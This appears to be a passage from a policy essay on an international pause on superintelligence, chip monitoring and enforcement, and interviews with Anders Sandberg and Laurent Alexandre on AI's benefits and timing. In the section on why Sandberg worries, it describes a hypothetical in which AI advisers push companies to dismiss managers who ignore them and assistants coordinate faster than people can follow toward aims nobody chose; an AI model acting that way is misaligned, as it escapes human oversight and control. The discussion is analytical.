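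There was little sign of that in November 2026. Fournes had argued that China understands the risks better and would gain from a pause because it is behind. That is also a reason for the leading country to refuse. Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation while Xi wanted to cooperate on safety. Trump did say the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details.

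If a country refuses, Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then let members use other means, presumably including sabotage, to "disrupt, slow, or impede" that country's work. Such means might work against a small state, but using them against a nuclear power could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

Greenberg asked Bourgon how easily a country could cheat. Bourgon said governments could begin with inspectors in data centres, but early rules would have to be blunt because inspectors can't easily tell permitted work from forbidden work. Better chips could detect which kind of task they are running and carry a licence that lapses unless the owner renews it every month or so. Engineers could also seal a chip in a case that destroys it if anyone interferes. He said most of the hardware exists and the main unsolved problem is making it tamper-proof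 when an adversary has it.

The concentrated supply chain for AI chips would help governments monitor a halt. Besides ASML, Pause IA points to Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as near-monopolies that governments could watch. Google and Huawei also design AI chips, but the supply chain still has far fewer companies than the market for most weapons. MIRI's draft borrows short-notice inspections from the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, and declared facilities from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

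Pause IA's list of precedents is less reassuring than the group intends. It includes the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union violated for years with a huge secret programme. The Montreal Protocol, which cut emissions of ozone-destroying substances by more than 99%, succeeded partly because industry had substitutes to sell. Specialised AI would have to be the substitute for superintelligence. Countries could probably detect a very large training run, but forbidden research would be much harder to detect.

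### The price of stopping

A halt would also delay whatever good superintelligence could do. Bourgon would like people to build one eventually if they could steer it, and he calls the slowing of nuclear power a tragedy in which governments gave up large benefits out of exaggerated fear. MIRI's draft exempts specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But it would block a harmless general model that is somewhat better than today's, because nobody can yet tell in advance which models are harmless. Blocking such a model would harm people whose illnesses it might have helped to cure.

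Enforcement would give some people a great deal of power. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could admit others. The coalition would monitor nearly all large collections of chips and track researchers. France would start without a seat, so a French voter who urged a deputy to support the treaty would be asking for rules that two foreign governments would largely control.

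Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Narrow mandates, openness and shared control could limit abuse by the enforcers. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a surveillance system can outlast the emergency that justified it, and the draft may need decades of surveillance.

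Bourgon says that he wouldn't want to live in a police state either, and hopes that custom would make some of the policing unnecessary. He says that tens of thousands of people could alter the genes of human embryos, but few do because colleagues shun those who try and funders drop them. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a scientist who edits an embryo has no prospect of earning billions, and no government thinks its security depends on being the first to do it.

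### The debate in late 2026

Some AI companies now want to slow down too, within limits. According to franceinfo's *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), Anthropic called in June for a worldwide system that would let developers agree to slow or suspend their work without fearing that a rival would overtake them. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

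Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI as well as whether they build it. He opposes a general pause. His November plan would require outside tests, let the government block risky training runs, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this wait. The plan would regulate AI development and repeatedly delay it, but would still let companies continue towards superintelligence.

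*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford compliance better than small ones, but Amodei's plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further than Amodei and has called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Pause IA also worries about regulatory capture, but it fears that companies with a say in the regulator's decisions would get a pause lifted too early.

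## What advanced AI could bring if it goes well

Selle's April 2025 interviews with Laurent Alexandre and Anders Sandberg deal with what people might gain from advanced AI. The Flares seems to have published no transcript of either episode, and none of Selle's questions to the two men are on public record. But both have covered the same subjects elsewhere. Sandberg spoke with host Gus Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, released eleven weeks after his episode with Selle. Alexandre has made his case in articles, talks and other interviews.

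### Sandberg on abundance

In a post-scarcity economy, automation makes most goods nearly free. Sandberg has worked for years on *Grand Futures*, an unfinished manuscript of about 1,400 pages on what a civilisation could achieve within the laws of physics. An early chapter is about how much wealth people could have. He hopes for machines that build objects atom by atom, but thinks robots, 3D printers and biotechnology would be enough to make most things cheap.

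Services matter more to him, because the rich spend much of their money on other people's work. AI could give everyone a coach, an accountant and a lawyer. Some of the benefit would cancel out, since anyone could use a thousand AI lawyers against a neighbour, who would then need AI lawyers too.

Other things would stay scarce no matter how much the robots made. Builders could put up any number of villas on Lake Como, Sandberg says, but only one can have the best view, and only one person can be the coolest at a party. Attention would also stay scarce, since AI could write a million songs a day without giving people more hours to listen. Political power would too, because one person's say over a decision shrinks as another's grows.

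Political power is the most serious of these, because those who have it can decide who gets the rest. Even if goods cost almost nothing to make, somebody still owns the factories. An economy could therefore reach post-scarcity in production and still leave many people poor, which is close to what David Krueger fears.

Sandberg suggests that people might learn to care less about status, perhaps with help from medicine, but he doubts many would want to. In one survey he mentions, only 9% of respondents said they would take a pill to make them kinder. He thinks people fear they would no longer be themselves.

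### How fast and how far

Docker asked what the world could achieve by 2040 if superintelligence arrived in 2030. Sandberg answered that the world might look surprisingly similar to today's, though much would have changed behind the scenes. Cargo from Taiwan would take just as long to ship, however intelligent the buyer, and regulators would still want to test a new aircraft. People also resist changes to their own work. Hospitals adopted the fingertip clip that measures blood oxygen within ten years because it didn't disrupt anyone's routine, whereas keyhole surgery took a generation of surgeons to become established.

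Heat sets a harder limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Sandberg says that using a hundred times more would warm the Earth by about one degree, however clean the source. People now use about 20 trillion watts, spread over a planet of 510 trillion square metres:

20 ÷ 510 ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre

A hundredfold increase would make that about 4 watts, roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists' best estimate is that such a doubling would cause three degrees of warming, so Sandberg's figure probably leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour. An AI-driven economy whose energy use grew by 30% a year would reach a hundredfold increase in under 18 years.

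He therefore expects data centres to move into orbit eventually, although cooling is difficult there because a computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. An ideal radiator at 20°C gives off about 420 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 2.4 square kilometres of radiating surface.

Sandberg is confident about the physics of the far future but much less confident about what people will want. Nothing from Earth will reach the Andromeda galaxy within a million years, because even light takes longer. Culture will determine whether anyone sets out, and whether they go as pilgrims, artists or competitors for resources. He would like future people to rule out cruelty and extinction permanently but leave most other choices open. He points out that if the Romans had fixed their values for all time, compassion would have counted for little.

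### Why Sandberg still worries

Sandberg put *Grand Futures* aside to finish a book on human autonomy, AI and existential risk, because that book felt more urgent. His hope is consistent with his concern, since the better the future could be, the more people would lose by going extinct. In Foresight Institute's *Post-Scarcity Civilizations & Cognitive Enhancement*, he says that long lives and the settlement of space would give us "a lot to look forward to".

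He has mixed feelings about language models. They learned a fair amount of alignment from human writing, more easily than he expected when he began thinking about AI safety in the 1990s. But they are the kind of opaque neural network that he and his Oxford colleagues had hoped to avoid. He still considers a single runaway superintelligence possible, but expects most of the danger to come from many AI systems that each behave well.

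In his example, every company has an excellent AI adviser. It recommends dismissing managers who ignore it, and the companies that follow this advice prosper. Everybody's AI assistants then begin to arrange things with each other faster than people can follow. Each assistant serves its owner, but together they pursue something that nobody chose. One day AI companies are mining the asteroid belt for nickel, and nobody can explain why the price of nickel rose so much.

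Docker recognised this as a form of gradual disempowerment and raised a good objection, that people in 1800 would also have thought our world had gone badly wrong. Sandberg replied that we arrived at ideas such as gender equality through a long human argument, whereas the nickel boom would come from software interacting with software. His reply is only partly convincing. By his own account, the Industrial Revolution ended the power of kings without anyone planning it, so the two cases differ in degree.

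Part of his remedy is reliability. In the early days of computing, John von Neumann showed how to build a dependable machine from undependable parts, by having three parts do the same job and taking a majority vote. If each part fails with probability p, and the vote-counter works, the trio fails with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three parts that each fail 10% of the time decide by majority vote, the group fails 2.8% of the time. Grouping nine parts into three trios, and taking a majority vote among the trios, lowers the rate to about 0.2%. Sandberg thinks AI might become reliable enough within a few years for developers to combine systems in a similar way and make errors very rare. But the calculation assumes that the parts fail independently. Three copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake, and a vote will not reveal a bad aim that all three share.

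### Alexandre and the IQ of machines

Alexandre, who founded the French health website Doctissimo, likes to compare AI with people by IQ. In the Revue Politique in 2023, he gave GPT-4 a verbal IQ of 155, higher than 99.989% of French people, and said ChatGPT's score was rising by three points a month. According to Patriots for Europe's *Relever le défi de l'intelligence artificielle en Europe* (2025), he told a conference in June 2023 that only 20,000 French people scored higher, although the percentage he gave in the Revue Politique works out to about 7,500.

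According to the summary in *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, the pace had become one point every 4.5 days by January 2025, which works out to about 81 points a year.

Psychologists make an IQ scale by testing a large sample of people and ranking the results. They set the average at 100 and let 15 points stand for one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. A year's gain of 81 points would therefore be 5.4 standard deviations. A machine that started level with the average person would soon have nobody left to overtake:

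| IQ | People who score higher | Time to get there from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 4 to 5 months |
| 155 | 1 in 8,100 | 8 months |
| 181 | 1 in 30 million | 1 year |
| 195 | 1 in 8 billion | 14 months |

Above about 195, extra IQ points have no meaning because no living person would rank that high. Real tests stop being informative at much lower scores, because hardly anyone in the sample reaches them.

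Because IQ is a rank, it also can't support Alexandre's prediction that human intelligence will be a thousandth of AI's within a decade. Someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Even if IQ did measure a quantity, gaining 81 points a year for ten years would raise GPT-4's score from 155 to about 965, less than ten times the human average.

An IQ for a machine can mean that it answered as many questions correctly as a person with that IQ, which is evidence of its skill at such questions. In people, the score is also evidence of other abilities, because those who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. A machine's abilities can be far more uneven, and its training data may have included similar questions. In July 2025, when models were already doing well on olympiad mathematics, Sandberg still wouldn't have trusted one to book him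 a flight. METR's graph of task lengths is a better guide to progress, because its scale isn't capped at the level of the best human.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses the same doubtful numbers, hypothetical machine IQs, in a much darker argument about human extinction.

Alexandre is nevertheless right about the direction. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Superintelligence* (Sola, 2026) recounts that Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, then announced that superintelligence was arriving and warned against handing society over to machines. Alexandre's dates have been less reliable. In 2023 he repeated Bill Gates's forecast that by 2025 children would learn to read from AI instead of a teacher.

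### School and work

Alexandre wrote in 2023 that school was as archaic as the medicine of 1750. He said that training an engineer takes thirty years, while educating an AI takes a few hours. Training a leading model takes much longer than a few hours, but its developers can then copy it as often as they like.

He expected education to become a branch of medicine from 2040, with parents selecting embryos for intelligence and doctors enhancing children's brains electronically. He argued that governments should provide universal brain development instead of a universal income, which would only leave people overtaken by AI idle until they went into a care home.

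He had two reasons for expecting so little from ordinary teaching. Halving class sizes in the first year of primary school in poor French districts reduced the share of pupils in great difficulty only from 40% to 37% in French and to 34% in mathematics. He also cited research that attributes more than half of the differences in intelligence to genes. The first result is disappointing but concerns a single reform. The second is weak evidence about how much better schools could help everyone. Height is even more heritable, yet people grew much taller when they ate better.

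His plan also has a timing problem. An embryo that parents choose today will not start work until the late 2040s. At the rate he gave in January 2025, AI would gain more than 1,600 points in twenty years. He may have had doubts himself, since the published proceedings of his 2023 talk describe brain enhancement as not a viable solution for humanity.

Alexandre's more recent advice takes less time to follow. *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying"), which he wrote with the essayist Olivier Babeau, recommends teaching yourself, taking very short courses and learning to direct several AI systems at once. He told de Pape, in *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe*, that at 18 he would start a company immediately. That may be good advice for a few years, but if AI overtakes nearly everyone, it will also become better than they are at directing AI. Sandberg imagines companies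 in which software does the managing, marketing and engineering, and the founder contributes only the will to start and perhaps some capital. An 18-year-old without capital would then need another source of income, and Alexandre has already rejected the most obvious one.

### How each man treats the danger

In 2023 Alexandre joked at the conference that banning AI would leave French children with Mandarin as their first language and French as an optional regional one. He sounded more worried in November 2026, when he spoke to the journalist Colombain (2026) in *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*. He wanted France to dismiss senior officials who don't understand AI, because he said the next president would be in office when superintelligence arrived. In the podcast version, *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, he argued that AI might govern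 better than politicians but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. He said people shouldn't let it improve itself without control or make decisions without their permission.

These limits would need an international agreement to work, which is hard to reconcile with his joke. Human permission may also become a formality, as it has for the drone pilots Sandberg describes, whose job is increasingly to approve what the software proposes and take the blame when it goes wrong. Officers have told him they don't want to remove people from the decision but would if their enemies did.

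Alexandre mostly works on preparing people for AI's arrival, while Sandberg asks what people must get right for that arrival to be good. Sandberg has a personal reason to be impatient, because he hopes for treatments that slow ageing and says each grey hair reminds him that they are late. Yet he told the Future of Life Institute podcast that "maybe we don't want reliability to increase too rapidly", because greater reliability would let AI transform the world.

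### Whether to hurry or to wait

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of everyone alive. Suppose that a superintelligence which went well would end all those deaths at once. That is far more than Sandberg expects in its first decade, so the assumption favours haste. Suppose also that it has a 75% chance of going well today, which matches Malo Bourgon's more hopeful days, and that failure kills everyone. If only people now alive count, waiting t years is worthwhile when the chance of success after the wait, s, is high enough that

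s × 0.9924^t > 0.75

Waiting one year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 75% to just under 76%. A ten-year wait would have to raise it to 81%. After about 38 years, even certain success wouldn't make up for the deaths in the meantime, and the real limit would come sooner because those still alive would be older. So great benefits are a good reason to accept a short delay that makes success somewhat more likely, but they count against a delay of several decades, which MIRI's draft treaty might require.

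People could reasonably disagree about how long to delay advanced AI. A man of 85 has roughly a one in ten chance of dying within a year, so for his own sake he should wait a year only if that raises the chance of success to 83%. A longtermist would wait much longer, because ten years is a tiny part of a future that might last a million years. A delay helps only if researchers use it to make AI safer, and the risk of nuclear war and other dangers remains meanwhile.

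People may also be able to get many of the benefits without taking all of the risk. Sandberg mentions a proposal by his friend, the engineer Eric Drexler, to build separate systems for planning, judging plans and carrying them out, instead of one superintelligence with aims of its own. Sandberg thinks this would still carry some risk. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) sees powerful AI as a continuum with no single point of arrival. If he is right, patients could get better drugs from specialised systems while developers delayed the most dangerous step, and hurrying to take that step would add only the benefits that those systems couldn't provide.
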